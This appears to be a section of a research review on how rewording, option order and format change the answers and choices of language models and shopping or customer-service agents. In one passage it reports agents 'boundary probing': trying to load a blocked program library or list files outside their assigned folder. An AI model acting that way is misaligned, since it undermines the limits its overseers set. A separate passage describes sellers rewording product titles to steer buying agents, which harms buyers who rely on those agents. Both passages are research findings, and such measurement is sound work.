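Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, looked more closely at individual questions. They gave 13 models four tests, two of factual knowledge and two of mathematics, and had the models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. GPT-4.1 mini produced the paraphrases, following instructions such as to reorder the clauses or use a polite tone. A paraphrase then had to pass three checks:

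- it shared less than 80% of its words with the original, which excluded trivial edits;
- GPT-4.1 mini judged that both versions asked for the same thing;
- a second program, trained to detect whether one sentence follows from another, found that each version implied the other.

Five people examined about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks in 92–98% of cases, depending on the test.

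Average accuracy usually differed by 0 to 5 points between the original wording and the paraphrases, and by 7.3 at most. Results on individual questions were much less stable. Faghih and colleagues compared the result for each question's original wording with the most common result across all its wordings. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, one was right and the other wrong for 23% of questions with Qwen3 0.6B. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, the same model gave both right and wrong answers in 47% of the paraphrase sets. These extremes come from a very small model. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 5% on MATH-500 and 15% on GSM8K.

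Some of the changes probably came from faulty paraphrases. On GSM8K, average accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points for all 13 models, strong and weak alike, as would happen if a few paraphrases in every hundred had changed the problem. A stricter check, in which GPT-5 also had to approve each paraphrase, supports this explanation. With it, the rate of changed results fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini, though it rose slightly for Qwen3 0.6B. Faulty paraphrases may therefore account for between a third and a half of the two GPT models' measured instability on this test.

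A small example shows how answers can change while the average stays the same. Suppose that a model answers ten questions under three wordings.

| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right |
| 2 | Right | Right | Right |
| 3 | Right | Right | Right |
| 4 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 5 | Right | Right | Right |
| 6 | Right | Right | Right |
| 7 | Right | Right | Wrong |
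| 8 | Right | Right | Right |
| 9 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 10 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Accuracy is the same under all three wordings, but any two wordings give different results on two of the ten questions. The model answers nine questions correctly under at least one wording, but only six under all three. The Brittlebench calculation would attribute 42% of the variance to the prompt. Yet ρ, the intraclass correlation from the previous section, would be 0, because all three wordings have the same success rate.

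A trust model needs the average to predict a success rate over many similar requests. If the second company sends the same mix of requests as the first and loses about the same amount on every failure, it can treat the three wordings as interchangeable. But predicting the outcome of a particular request requires the individual answers. Suppose the company tries out a large refund in wording A, sees it approved, and then submits the same case in wording B. Even if the average is steady across wordings, the second decision may still differ from the first.

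Brittlebench's published averages allow a rough estimate of ρ for test questions. The variance of a model's average accuracy over the original and the 15 changed versions, divided by μ(1 − μ), is about 0.0024 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.0035 for GPT-5 and 0.018 for Llama 3.1 8B. At these values, 100 interactions under one phrasing would count as 81, 74 and 36 independent ones respectively, compared with 3.9 at ρ = 0.25. The estimates may be too low because they pool six tests, and a change's gain on one test can hide its loss on another. Accuracy on test questions also may not vary with wording in the same way as a decision to pay a refund.

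### Right on any wording, right on every wording

Faghih and colleagues measure unreliability by the gap between the share of questions a model answers correctly under at least one wording and the share it answers correctly under every wording. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of questions correctly in their original wording, 85.7% under at least one wording, and 58.5% under every wording. Nearly a quarter of the questions it originally answered correctly therefore received a wrong answer under some paraphrase.

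For a company that can't control how its customers write, "right on every wording" is the more cautious figure. But both figures depend on the number of wordings, since each extra paraphrase makes at least one success and at least one failure more likely. Even if wording made no difference, random variation would cause a model with a 95% chance of answering correctly on each run to get all of nine wordings right only 63% of the time. Faghih and colleagues used settings meant to remove randomness but report no reruns of identical prompts, so the gap may include some random variation.

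The researchers interpret a correct answer under any wording as a sign that the model has the relevant knowledge but cannot always retrieve it. They therefore asked seven models to paraphrase each question in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, before answering it. Six models gave more correct answers, but most of the six also gave more wrong ones because they declined fewer questions. GPT-3.5 rose from 9% to 12% correct but from 40% to 68% wrong, which would be a poor tradeoff for an agent that handles money.

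### The dispute over scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. One common method ignores the model's written answer and checks which option label the model assigns the highest probability as the next token. If the prompt asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option B", the model is likely to begin with "I", so the probabilities of the bare labels may reveal little about its choice. Other methods search the reply for an exact string and mark a correct answer wrong if it is worded differently.

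The researchers tested seven models under 12 prompt templates and scored the replies with both the usual rules and a language model judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates under the rules and 0.5 points under the judge. For the four open-weight models, the average correlation between rankings across templates was 0.30 under the rules and 0.92 under the judge. Better rules also helped, as the rankings were about equally stable under both methods on a mathematics test where the scoring program recognises equivalent expressions.

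This seriously challenges the 2023 results. Sclar and colleagues scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the options or by matching the text at the start of the reply. Under text matching, 24% of single format changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points, compared with 11% under probability comparison. When Hua and colleagues tested a Llama 2 model on their own templates, using the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14 points to 1.8. Scoring may therefore explain a large part of the 76-point difference, although the two studies used different tasks and formats.

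The evidence for stability is much weaker for individual answers. To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had three students grade the answers to 50 questions from each of six tests, under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of questions overall, but for only 52% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers take these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact. But according to the human graders, more than a quarter of the questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. The averages were stable despite these changes, as in the ten-question example.

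Later results also show changes that rigid matching cannot explain. Faghih and colleagues treated equivalent numbers as the same answer in the mathematics tests, and accepted a mark on factual questions only when at least three of four language-model judges agreed. Many answers still changed. Rigid matching is a more plausible explanation for some of the changes in Brittlebench, which counts only the letter inside an answer tag. In a separate analysis of Claude Opus 4.5, Romanou and colleagues excluded replies from which they could not extract an answer. Three word-level changes still lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, compared with an average of 5.1 for the same changes in the main results. Scoring may not explain the whole difference, because the separate analysis also gave more weight to the larger tests.

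Having a language model grade the responses does not settle every question about wording either. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) used a model to grade responses to 12,000 instructions, each in 11 versions, and found that quality varied considerably across versions. But some of the rewrites deliberately added ambiguity or irrelevant background, which could reasonably lead to a different response.

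Rigid scoring can be appropriate for a trust record. If the payments company's software accepts only the word "APPROVE", a reply of "Yes, this refund is fine" won't trigger the payment. The customer doesn't get the money, even though a benchmark designer can call the failure a scoring error. An evaluator can separate the two problems by recording both whether the decision was right and whether the software could read it.

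### Larger models and models that reason

Larger models' results generally change less when a question is paraphrased. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen3 in normal mode and in reasoning mode, where the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The table shows how often the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across wordings. Sizes are in billions of weights.

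| Qwen3 size | GSM8K, normal | GSM8K, reasoning | SimpleQA, normal | SimpleQA, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 17.7% | 12.5% | 9.1% | 28.4% |
| 1.7 | 11.4% | 7.2% | 21.8% | 13.7% |
| 4 | 5.7% | 3.8% | 20.3% | 18.8% |
| 8 | 4.8% | 2.8% | 16.3% | 20.2% |
| 14 | 3.3% | 3.1% | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| 32 | 4.1% | 3.1% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

In mathematics, both larger size and reasoning made models more stable, with little further gain beyond 14 billion parameters. On SimpleQA, reasoning made the three largest models less stable. These figures count changes between a wrong answer and a refusal to answer, so they measure more than correctness. The smallest model's figure in normal mode is low because it declined to answer 90% of the original questions.

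Part of the improvement in mathematics follows from higher accuracy, since a model that gets nearly everything right has few answers left to change. Xie and colleagues similarly found that instructions with higher average scores also had more stable scores, and described this as a scaling law. But their scores could not exceed 100, and an average close to that maximum leaves little room for variation.

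Size protects less dependably against odd formatting. In the separator experiments, Llama 3.1 70B had a gap of 40 points on a common-sense test, compared with 29 for the 8B version. In Brittlebench, the worst losses averaged over the four groups were 11.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.7 for the 70B version, but Qwen3 8B lost more than the smaller Qwen3 4B. GPT-5 lost 5.1 points, more than the 3.6 lost by Qwen3 32B.

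Three word-level changes that introduced errors into the input lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 2.8 points without step-by-step reasoning and 2.4 points with it. The changes also lowered the quality of the written reasoning, as graded by GPT-5, which may be why reasoning helped so little. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its losses in Brittlebench may overstate its losses at a higher reasoning setting. Both commercial models date from 2025, and more capable ones have since replaced them.

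## Experiments on agents that carry out tasks and buy goods

An agent that handles refunds looks up the order, checks the policy, perhaps asks the customer a question, and issues a payment. Rewording could matter more for such an agent than on test questions, because a misreading at the first step affects all the later ones. It could also matter less, because an unexpected reply from a tool gives the agent a chance to correct itself.

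### Reworded requests and failing tools

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two sets of tasks. The first was 165 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The second came from tau-bench, in which the agent works in an airline's customer service, talks to a simulated customer and can issue refunds or change bookings. A tau-bench run succeeds only if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26.

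Each model attempted every task five times in its original wording, and then under five paraphrases. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases in the style of a hurried customer, with abbreviations, sentence fragments, missing capitals and small typing errors, so they mix paraphrase with format change. In tau-bench, the simulated customer kept up the same style for the rest of the conversation. The researchers summarise the effect in a prompt-robustness ratio:

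R = min(accuracy with paraphrases / accuracy with the original wording, 1)

An agent that completes 80% of tasks in the original wording and 72% when they are paraphrased has a ratio of 0.9. The ratio is capped at 1, so an agent that does better with the paraphrases scores the same as one whose accuracy doesn't change.

The researchers calculated similar ratios for two other disturbances. In one, the test program made some tool calls fail, for example with a time-out or a server error. In the other, it changed the field names and date formats in the tools' data. Most models scored close to 1 on both, particularly in tau-bench, but their scores for rewording varied widely. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy from rewording in tau-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The newest models generally showed modest improvements.

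Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline's tools limit the damage from a misreading because they allow only a few valid sequences of actions, whereas an agent that misreads a GAIA question can start an entirely different web search. If so, misreadings should also do less damage with the refund agent, whose tools also allow few actions. The explanation is plausible, but the two sets of tasks differ in many other ways.

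The agents may have coped better with tool faults than with rewording partly because they met so few faults. The test program triggered a fault in 20% of calls, but the published procedure then automatically retries the call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of these cases, so only about 2% of all calls return an error to the agent. In the rewording test, every run used altered text.

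### When the ratio is 1 and outcomes still change

Suppose an agent completes 20 of the 26 airline tasks in their original wording. When the tasks are paraphrased, it fails three of those 20 but completes three that it failed before. Its accuracy is the same, so the ratio is 1, although the outcome has changed on six tasks, or 23%. As with test questions, average accuracy can stay the same while many individual results change.

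The ratio also depends on the agent's initial accuracy. A loss of five percentage points gives a ratio of 0.94 if accuracy starts at 90%, but 0.75 if it starts at 20%. Part of the newest models' improvement could therefore come from higher initial accuracy rather than smaller losses.

Rabanser and colleagues publish a measure of outcome consistency that can be used to calculate the noise floor, the share of tasks on which two identical runs disagree. If a task succeeds in a share p of its five identical runs, its consistency is (2p − 1)². This equals 1 when all five runs agree and 0.04 when they split three to two. If the average consistency is C, the noise floor is 0.625 × (1 − C). With C = 0.8, it would be 12.5%, so changed outcomes on six airline tasks would exceed it, but changes on three tasks (12%) would not. Consistency was only modest for all the models, even though the researchers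 set the temperature to 0 wherever they could. Comparing one original run with one paraphrased run would therefore reveal little about the effect of paraphrasing.

### Who wrote the paraphrases and who played the customer

Rabanser and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to keep all the information in each request when paraphrasing it, but the only filter they describe removed stray formatting and very short variants. In one of their examples, a GAIA-style question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the country or its capital. In another example, from a stronger setting that the main results did not use, a customer who would like to leave after 11 a.m. becomes one who wants nothing before 11. An agent might reasonably book different flights for the two.

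The simulated customer is a language model too. It can supply missing details, answer questions and correct misunderstandings, but it may do so more patiently or clearly than a real traveller. Its replies can also vary between runs, which makes it harder to attribute a failure to the agent.

Another limitation is that the researchers used only one scaffold for each set of tasks. The scaffold is the code around the model that presents the tools, interprets the model's commands and determines when the run ends. A different scaffold might make the same model much less sensitive to wording by restating every request in a standard form before the model acts. The ratio therefore describes a model together with its scaffold.

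### What carries over when the instructions are vague

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models prompts as open as "Do what you want." and "You have no assigned task." The models worked in folders of records for four invented public services, such as a town's participatory budget and a hospital's ward planning. Each run lasted up to 50 turns, with one action per turn, such as reading or writing a file.

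The researchers classified the runs by the files they left. Boilerplate files are generic or trivially short, or contain nothing checkable against the records. A grounded run leaves at least one file with checkable content, and all of that content is correct. A contradicting run leaves a file that conflicts with the records. Many runs left no file.

To test the effect of phrasing, Kozachek and Srivastava reworded two of the prompts in two ways each. For example, they changed "Do what you want." to "Do whatever you would like to do." They tried the four new wordings on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with ten runs per wording in each service, for a total of 320 runs.

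Each model's broad class of outcome stayed the same under every rewording. Llama left boilerplate in 47 of its 160 runs and never left a grounded or contradicting file. Qwen left grounded files in 12 of its 160 runs and never left boilerplate. The class is coarse, however, because it describes only the runs in which a model wrote something.

How often each model did these things varied much more. Llama produced something or set itself a task in 30% to 100% of runs, depending on the service and rewording. In the education service, 60% of Qwen's runs under the original prompt included a statement in its reasoning that it needed an instruction, compared with none under one rewording and all under the other. Using the results from any one of these wordings to predict the other two would have given badly wrong estimates.

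The sharpest change was in boundary probing, where a model tests the limits of its environment, for example by trying to load a blocked program library or list files outside its assigned folder. In a nearly empty test environment without the public-service records, one of the two models averaged 2.7–3.7 probing turns per run under the original prompts and 0.0–0.1 under the rewordings. In the town-budget service, however, rewording "Do what you want" raised Llama's rate from 0.13 to between 0.6 and 1.0.

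Some of these differences may not come from wording. When Kozachek and Srivastava later repeated the unchanged "Do what you want." prompt in the town-budget service, Llama's production rate rose from 53% (8 of 15 runs) to 100% (15 of 15). The rewordings had given 80–100%, so they raised the rate no more than repeating the original prompt did. Chance would not usually produce so large an increase, which suggests that something about the hosted model had changed between the two dates. Such a change could also have contributed to the fall in probing.

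The results still suggest that an evaluator can rely on some parts of a record more than others. An evaluator could have used Llama's record under one wording to predict correctly that there would be poor files under another, but not how many. A low rate of probing under one wording would be weak evidence of a low rate under another.

This matters because institutions already use such rates. The authors' own university, in Europe, used the test to choose an assistant for admissions advice, and counted boundary probing and contradicting files as failures. It chose Mistral-Small-2603, which had no contradicting files and averaged 0.02 probing turns per run under the original open-ended prompts. The rewording tests did not include that model.

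There is some evidence of stability for more models. Nine models behaved nearly the same when told to look at the files and see what needed doing as they did with the open prompts. They read the records in 90% of runs, compared with 97% with the open prompts, and produced something in 19%, compared with 17%. This was a stricter test than a paraphrase, because the new instruction pointed the agents to the files.

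### Where a product stands on the page

The effect of option order is easier to isolate with shopping agents, because a shop can list the same goods in any order. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. The agent receives a screenshot and an instruction to choose a product that would suit a typical person.

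The researchers generated 500 pages for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. On every page they shuffled the products and randomly varied the prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and tags such as "Sponsored". Because they placed the products at random, a preference for one position could not be explained by better products appearing there.

To separate the influences, they fitted a conditional logit model. It gives each product j a score, U_j, which adds up the contributions of position, price, rating and the other features. The probability that the agent selects product j is then:

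P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k), where the sum runs over all eight products

The published position effects imply the following chances of selection for eight identical products. If position had no effect, every figure would be 12.5%.

| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23% | 12% | 20% |
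| Top row, column 4 | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 5% | 4% | 12% |

All three models favoured the top row, but each preferred different columns. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top could offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and a 17% price rise for Gemini. Position effects persisted when the agents received a plain text list instead of a screenshot, so the effects do not depend on how the models process images.

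An update can change these preferences. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly favoured the bottom row, but in the same experiment the official release favoured the top row, where a product's odds of selection were about 1.8 times as high as in the bottom row. Gemini's preference for the top row also grew significantly between August and September 2025 without a change of version name, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant change. A trust record therefore needs to include the model version and the date as well as the order of the options.

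Allouah and colleagues also told the agents not to let position influence them, but most of the effect remained. Adding that the user was price-sensitive changed the effect much more. Their estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 would originally have accepted about twice the price for a product in the top row, but only 11% and 7% more, respectively, after this addition. For Gemini, the preference for the top row reversed. Position seems to matter less when the instruction is specific, so a position effect measured with a vague request may not carry over to a precise one.

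### Counterbalancing

An experimenter who always lists the same product first can't tell whether an agent prefers that product or the first position. Counterbalancing solves this by showing every order equally often. Two products have only two possible orders, but eight have 40,320, so Allouah and colleagues shuffled them at random, which puts each product in each position equally often on average.

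In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how strongly a seller's claims influence shopping agents. Each trial showed the agent two products with the same rating and matching specifications, one of which carried an extra sentence, such as "Only a few left in stock." The researchers raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time, and used the extra price as a measure of the sentence's influence. They counterbalanced the trials so that each product carried the sentence equally often and came first equally often.

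In the main tests, GPT-4o chose the first-listed product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. Moving a product from second place to first therefore raised its chance of selection by 12.6 percentage points on average (2 × 56.3 − 100). In the conditions where the sentence had little influence, the agent chose the first product about 65% of the time, which implies a rise of about 30 points. Many trials included a price difference large enough to determine the choice, so the overall figure understates the effect of order in close decisions. The trials also reused only six pairs of products, so they are weaker evidence about new products than the same number of trials with more varied products would be.

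Counterbalancing averages out the effect of product order, but the agent's choices still depend on it. Suppose an agent chooses product A 90% of the time when A is listed first and 50% of the time when A is listed second. Its counterbalanced rate is 70%, but each purchase uses only one order, so the buyer's chance of getting A is either 90% or 50%. The 70% figure would correctly predict A's share of many purchases split evenly between the two orders, but not its share in a shop with a fixed ranking.

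The average can even make a completely biased agent look neutral. An agent that always takes whichever option comes first chooses option A in exactly half of a counterbalanced set of trials, which is also the rate expected from an agent that picks at random. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first option in about 97% of trials, so Buecheler and colleagues left it out of their comparisons between models.

The same problem could affect the refund agent. If half of its recorded requests ended with "Reply APPROVE or REFUSE" and half with "Reply REFUSE or APPROVE", the overall success rate would not show how well it performs with either wording. The second company would need the success rate for the wording on its own form.

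### The same model in another layout

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) studied 17 models with ABxLab, a program that alters web pages before an agent reads them. The agent had two product pages open in separate browser tabs and put one of the products in the basket. The researchers used 50 pairs of similar products, in random order, and added sales messages to some pages. They repeated the experiment with pairs matched on rating, and then with pairs matched on both rating and price. Thirty people made 50 choices each in the original version.

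The table shows how much being viewed first changed a product's chance of selection, in percentage points, for six of the models and for the human participants. An asterisk marks effects that differed significantly from zero.

| Chooser | Original pairs | Same rating | Same rating and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8* | +92.0* | +92.7* |
| GPT-5 | +16.7* | −2.1 | −5.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | +7.7 | −6.2* | −13.6* |
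| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | −38.3* | −23.5* |
| GPT-4o | −10.0 | −26.5* | −39.5* |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4* | −53.6* | −42.7* |
| People | +4.0 | Not tested | Not tested |

With the original pairs, only four of the 17 models showed a significant order effect. When the ratings matched, 13 did, and 12 of those favoured the product they viewed second. Order had more influence when the products differed less, so a record of easy purchases would miss much of this sensitivity.

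People showed no significant order effect, but neither did most of the models under the same conditions. The experiment was also too imprecise to detect moderate effects, since even a 21-point difference for GPT-4o Mini was not significant. The human comparison therefore shows a clear difference only for the models with extreme effects. A fair comparison with the others would require people to choose between the matched pairs as well.

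Whether a model favours earlier or later options can depend on the layout. GPT-4o leaned towards the first option in the tests by Buecheler and colleagues, where both products appeared in one prompt, but towards the second in Cherep and colleagues' matched pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the top row of Allouah and colleagues' shop and the first item in their text list, but it too favoured the second page in ABxLab. Agents may favour the page they open last because it is closest to the end of their context. The products and instructions also differed between the experiments, so layout may not fully explain the results.

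An evaluator could not use a position effect measured in one of these shops to correct a record from another. Each team used its own scaffold and a simplified shop in which the agent had to choose one of the products on offer. None of these experiments shows how often the order of products would change a purchase when the agent can search further, ask the buyer a question or decide not to buy.

### When sellers choose the words

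Much of the text that a buying agent reads in a marketplace comes from sellers, who want the agent to choose their products. Allouah and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 how often the buying agent had chosen each product, then told it to rewrite the title of one product in each category without inventing any features. The new titles raised the products' share of purchases by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

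Most of the new titles had no significant effect, but a quarter of the combinations of product and buyer showed large gains, of up to 23.6 points. One mouse pad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 when its new title mentioned the material and waterproofing earlier and added the word "Large" (the old title already gave the dimensions). The same title gained 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and had no significant effect with Gemini. The new titles came from a seller with sales data and a reason to look for favourable wording, so these gains are weak evidence about the effect of an ordinary paraphrase.

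Buecheler and colleagues also tested the buyer's side, using four equivalent wordings of the instruction to recommend a product. Claims of greater popularity had more influence than weaker ones under every wording. But the estimated influence of the strongest sentences, measured as a share of the price, shifted by up to about 8 percentage points, and two of them swapped ranks under one wording. As in the public-service experiments, the broad pattern was more stable across wordings than the exact figures.

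Format also affected Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. A claim that a product was a bestseller with over 10,000 customers could offset a 2.0% price increase when Jev received the product details as ordinary text, and a 10.8% increase when it received them as a structured data object.

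## Experiments on choices with no correct answer

Suppose a customer asks for a refund two days after the deadline, and the shop's policy leaves such cases to the agent. Approval and refusal are both defensible, so there is no correct answer, but the second company still needs to know which the agent is likely to choose. Much of the conduct that trust models try to predict is also discretionary, such as whether an agent cooperates, shares or judges a dispute fairly.

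A model tends to answer consistently when a question has a correct answer, because training rewards that answer however the question is worded. For example, the answers to two wordings of 7 times 8 can match simply because both are 56. A discretionary choice has no correct answer to keep responses consistent, so a small edit to the text may change a model's choice if it only slightly favours one option. The shopping experiments hinted at this, since order had more influence when the products were closely matched. Without correct answers, researchers can measure only whether a model's choices agree between phrasings, and a changed choice is not necessarily worse.

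### The same dilemma from another point of view

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran the largest experiment of this sort. Four models decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault in each of 2,939 forum dilemmas. The models could also ask for more information. The table lists the flip rates by model, alongside two measures of noise.

| Model | Surface edits | Change of viewpoint | Three identical runs not unanimous | Two identical runs disagree (estimate) |
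|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% | 8.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% | 6.5% |

The overall flip rate for surface edits, 7.5%, is within the published noise range of 4–13%, but the two are measured differently. The noise figure counts a dilemma if any of three identical runs differed, while a flip compares a single run on the edited text with the most common verdict on the original. When one of three runs differs from the other two, two of the three possible pairs disagree, so the chance that two identical runs disagree is about two thirds of the published figure. The last column gives this estimate.

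On this fairer comparison, surface edits had no visible effect on DeepSeek V3 and little on Qwen2.5, but they changed GPT-4.1's verdicts nearly three times as often as a rerun would. That is still only about five extra changes per hundred verdicts. Some of those changes may be reasonable, because one type of surface edit deleted a sentence. In a dispute about body image, the deleted sentence gave the narrator's height, age and weight.

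Changing the viewpoint flipped 24.3% of verdicts, far above the noise for every model. The verdicts on 37.9% of the dilemmas stayed the same under the surface edits but flipped when the viewpoint changed. Across all the edits to the dilemmas, 58% of flips moved the narrator from blamed to cleared or the reverse. The others only redistributed the blame, for example from the narrator alone to everyone.

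### Whether a change of narrator keeps the meaning

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was not one of the judges, wrote two retellings of each dilemma. One put the story in the third person and called the narrator "the main person", which flipped 27.3% of verdicts. The other kept the first person but removed the forum's vocabulary, which flipped 21.3%.

A careful human judge could reasonably decide the third-person version differently, so the third-person flips are not clear evidence of unreliability. People who describe their own quarrels have an interest in the outcome, and a judge may discount their account more than the same account from an outsider. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that such rewriting can change how responsible or deliberate a person seems.

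This defence does not apply to the first-person version, in which the same interested party tells the same story. But that version replaces the forum's standard question, "Am I the asshole?", with "Am I at fault?", and a driver who skids on ice into a parked car may be at fault without having behaved badly. One passage of the paper also describes evaluation instructions tailored to each way of telling the story. If those were used, the models received new instructions along with the new text. The 24.3% probably reflects several changes, and the published results do not isolate the effect of the narrator.

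It may not matter for prediction whether the flips were reasonable. The first company might forward customers' emails, while staff at the second summarise each complaint in the third person. If the agent judges the two kinds of text differently, the first company's record will mislead the second company even if both judgments are fair.

### The same instructions in another place

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the dilemmas unchanged and varied how they asked for a verdict. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt flipped 22.5% of verdicts on 100 original dilemmas. This change leaves the facts and the question intact, so a loss of meaning can't explain the flips. The rate would probably be lower on the forum's ordinary mix of cases. The sample contained equal numbers of four verdicts, but in the full set more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party,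 and those were the most stable.

Moving the instructions flipped 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but only 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, even though GPT-4.1 had been the steadiest of the four models when the viewpoint changed. The models' ranking on one kind of change therefore did not predict their ranking on the other, so a single sensitivity score for each model would be misleading.

Asking for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it changed 22.8% of verdicts. Giving the models only the dilemma, with no instructions, changed 55%, partly because the models often offered advice without blaming anyone. Removing the instructions is closer to setting a new task than rephrasing the old one. The 55% figure is also less reliable, because a language model had to sort the free-form replies into verdicts, and two people who sorted 100 replies agreed on only 66% of them.

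### What repeated runs can predict

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that verdicts were more likely to flip when a model was inconsistent on the original text. To measure this, they put 200 dilemmas to each model 15 times and calculated the normalised entropy of the verdicts:

NE = −(1/log 5) Σ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict k. Entropy is 0 if every run agrees and 1 if all five verdicts are equally common. The researchers calculated it from 14 of the runs and used the other as the reference for flips, so that no run contributed to both measures. The correlation between entropy and flip rate ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3 in the main results, although the abstract gives a range of 0.37 to 0.71. The predicted flip rate rose from 15–25% at an entropy of 0.05 to 35–55% at 0.4.

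This looks useful for a trust model, because rerunning an old request is easier than writing good paraphrases. An evaluator could give less weight to outcomes where the agent's choice varies between runs. But a rough calculation shows the limits of the idea. An entropy of 0.4 corresponds to a split of about nine runs to five. Two runs drawn from such a split disagree about 46% of the time (2 × 9/14 × 5/14) even when the wording is the same, so the predicted flip rate is roughly what noise alone would produce. At an entropy of 0.05, runs with the same wording would disagree only about 3% of the time. The other 12–22 percentage points must come from the edits, some of which added relevant facts.

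Repeated runs therefore identify requests whose outcomes are hard to predict under any wording, but they do not show which requests are safe to reword. If the refund agent approved a late claim 14 times out of 14 under the first company's template, the second company would still have reason to test its own template.

### Naming the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a standard test of cooperation. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the game repeats, cooperating can benefit a player because the other may cooperate in return.

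*Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (Ong, 2026) tested GPT-4o and the open-weight model Mistral-Nemo on three wordings of the game. In all three, each player lost 1 unit if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, that player lost nothing and the other lost 5.

- The standard prompt opened with "You are playing an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma game" and described prisoners who cooperate or defect and serve years in prison.
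- The second prompt called it just "a game" but kept the prisoners, the sentences and the two verbs.
- The neutral prompt described "a competition" in which players choose X or Y and lose dollars.

Ong then swapped the labels in each wording, so that the option called "cooperate" had the consequences of defecting. Each condition had 20 runs, and Ong measured the model's choice in the first round. The table restates the results as the percentage of runs in which the model chose the option with the consequences of cooperation, whatever its label.

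| Wording and labels | GPT-4o, direct answer | GPT-4o, with reasoning | Mistral-Nemo, direct answer | Mistral-Nemo, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, usual labels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Standard, swapped labels | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Game unnamed, usual labels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Game unnamed, swapped labels | 70% | 35% | 0% | 15% |
| Neutral, X cooperates | 75% | 95% | 100% | 89% |
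| Neutral, Y cooperates | 70% | 100% | 90% | 75% |

With the usual labels, switching from the standard to the neutral wording made only a modest difference. The largest drop was for GPT-4o without reasoning, from 20 cooperative choices out of 20 to 15. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

The runs with swapped labels are better evidence of why the models cooperated. In the standard wording, both models still chose the word "cooperate" in every run, even though it now led to the longer prison sentence if both players chose it. With the labels X and Y, they mostly chose by the consequences. An agent that follows the word and one that follows the consequences would have identical records under the usual wording, and would differ only when a new partner described the same deal in other terms.

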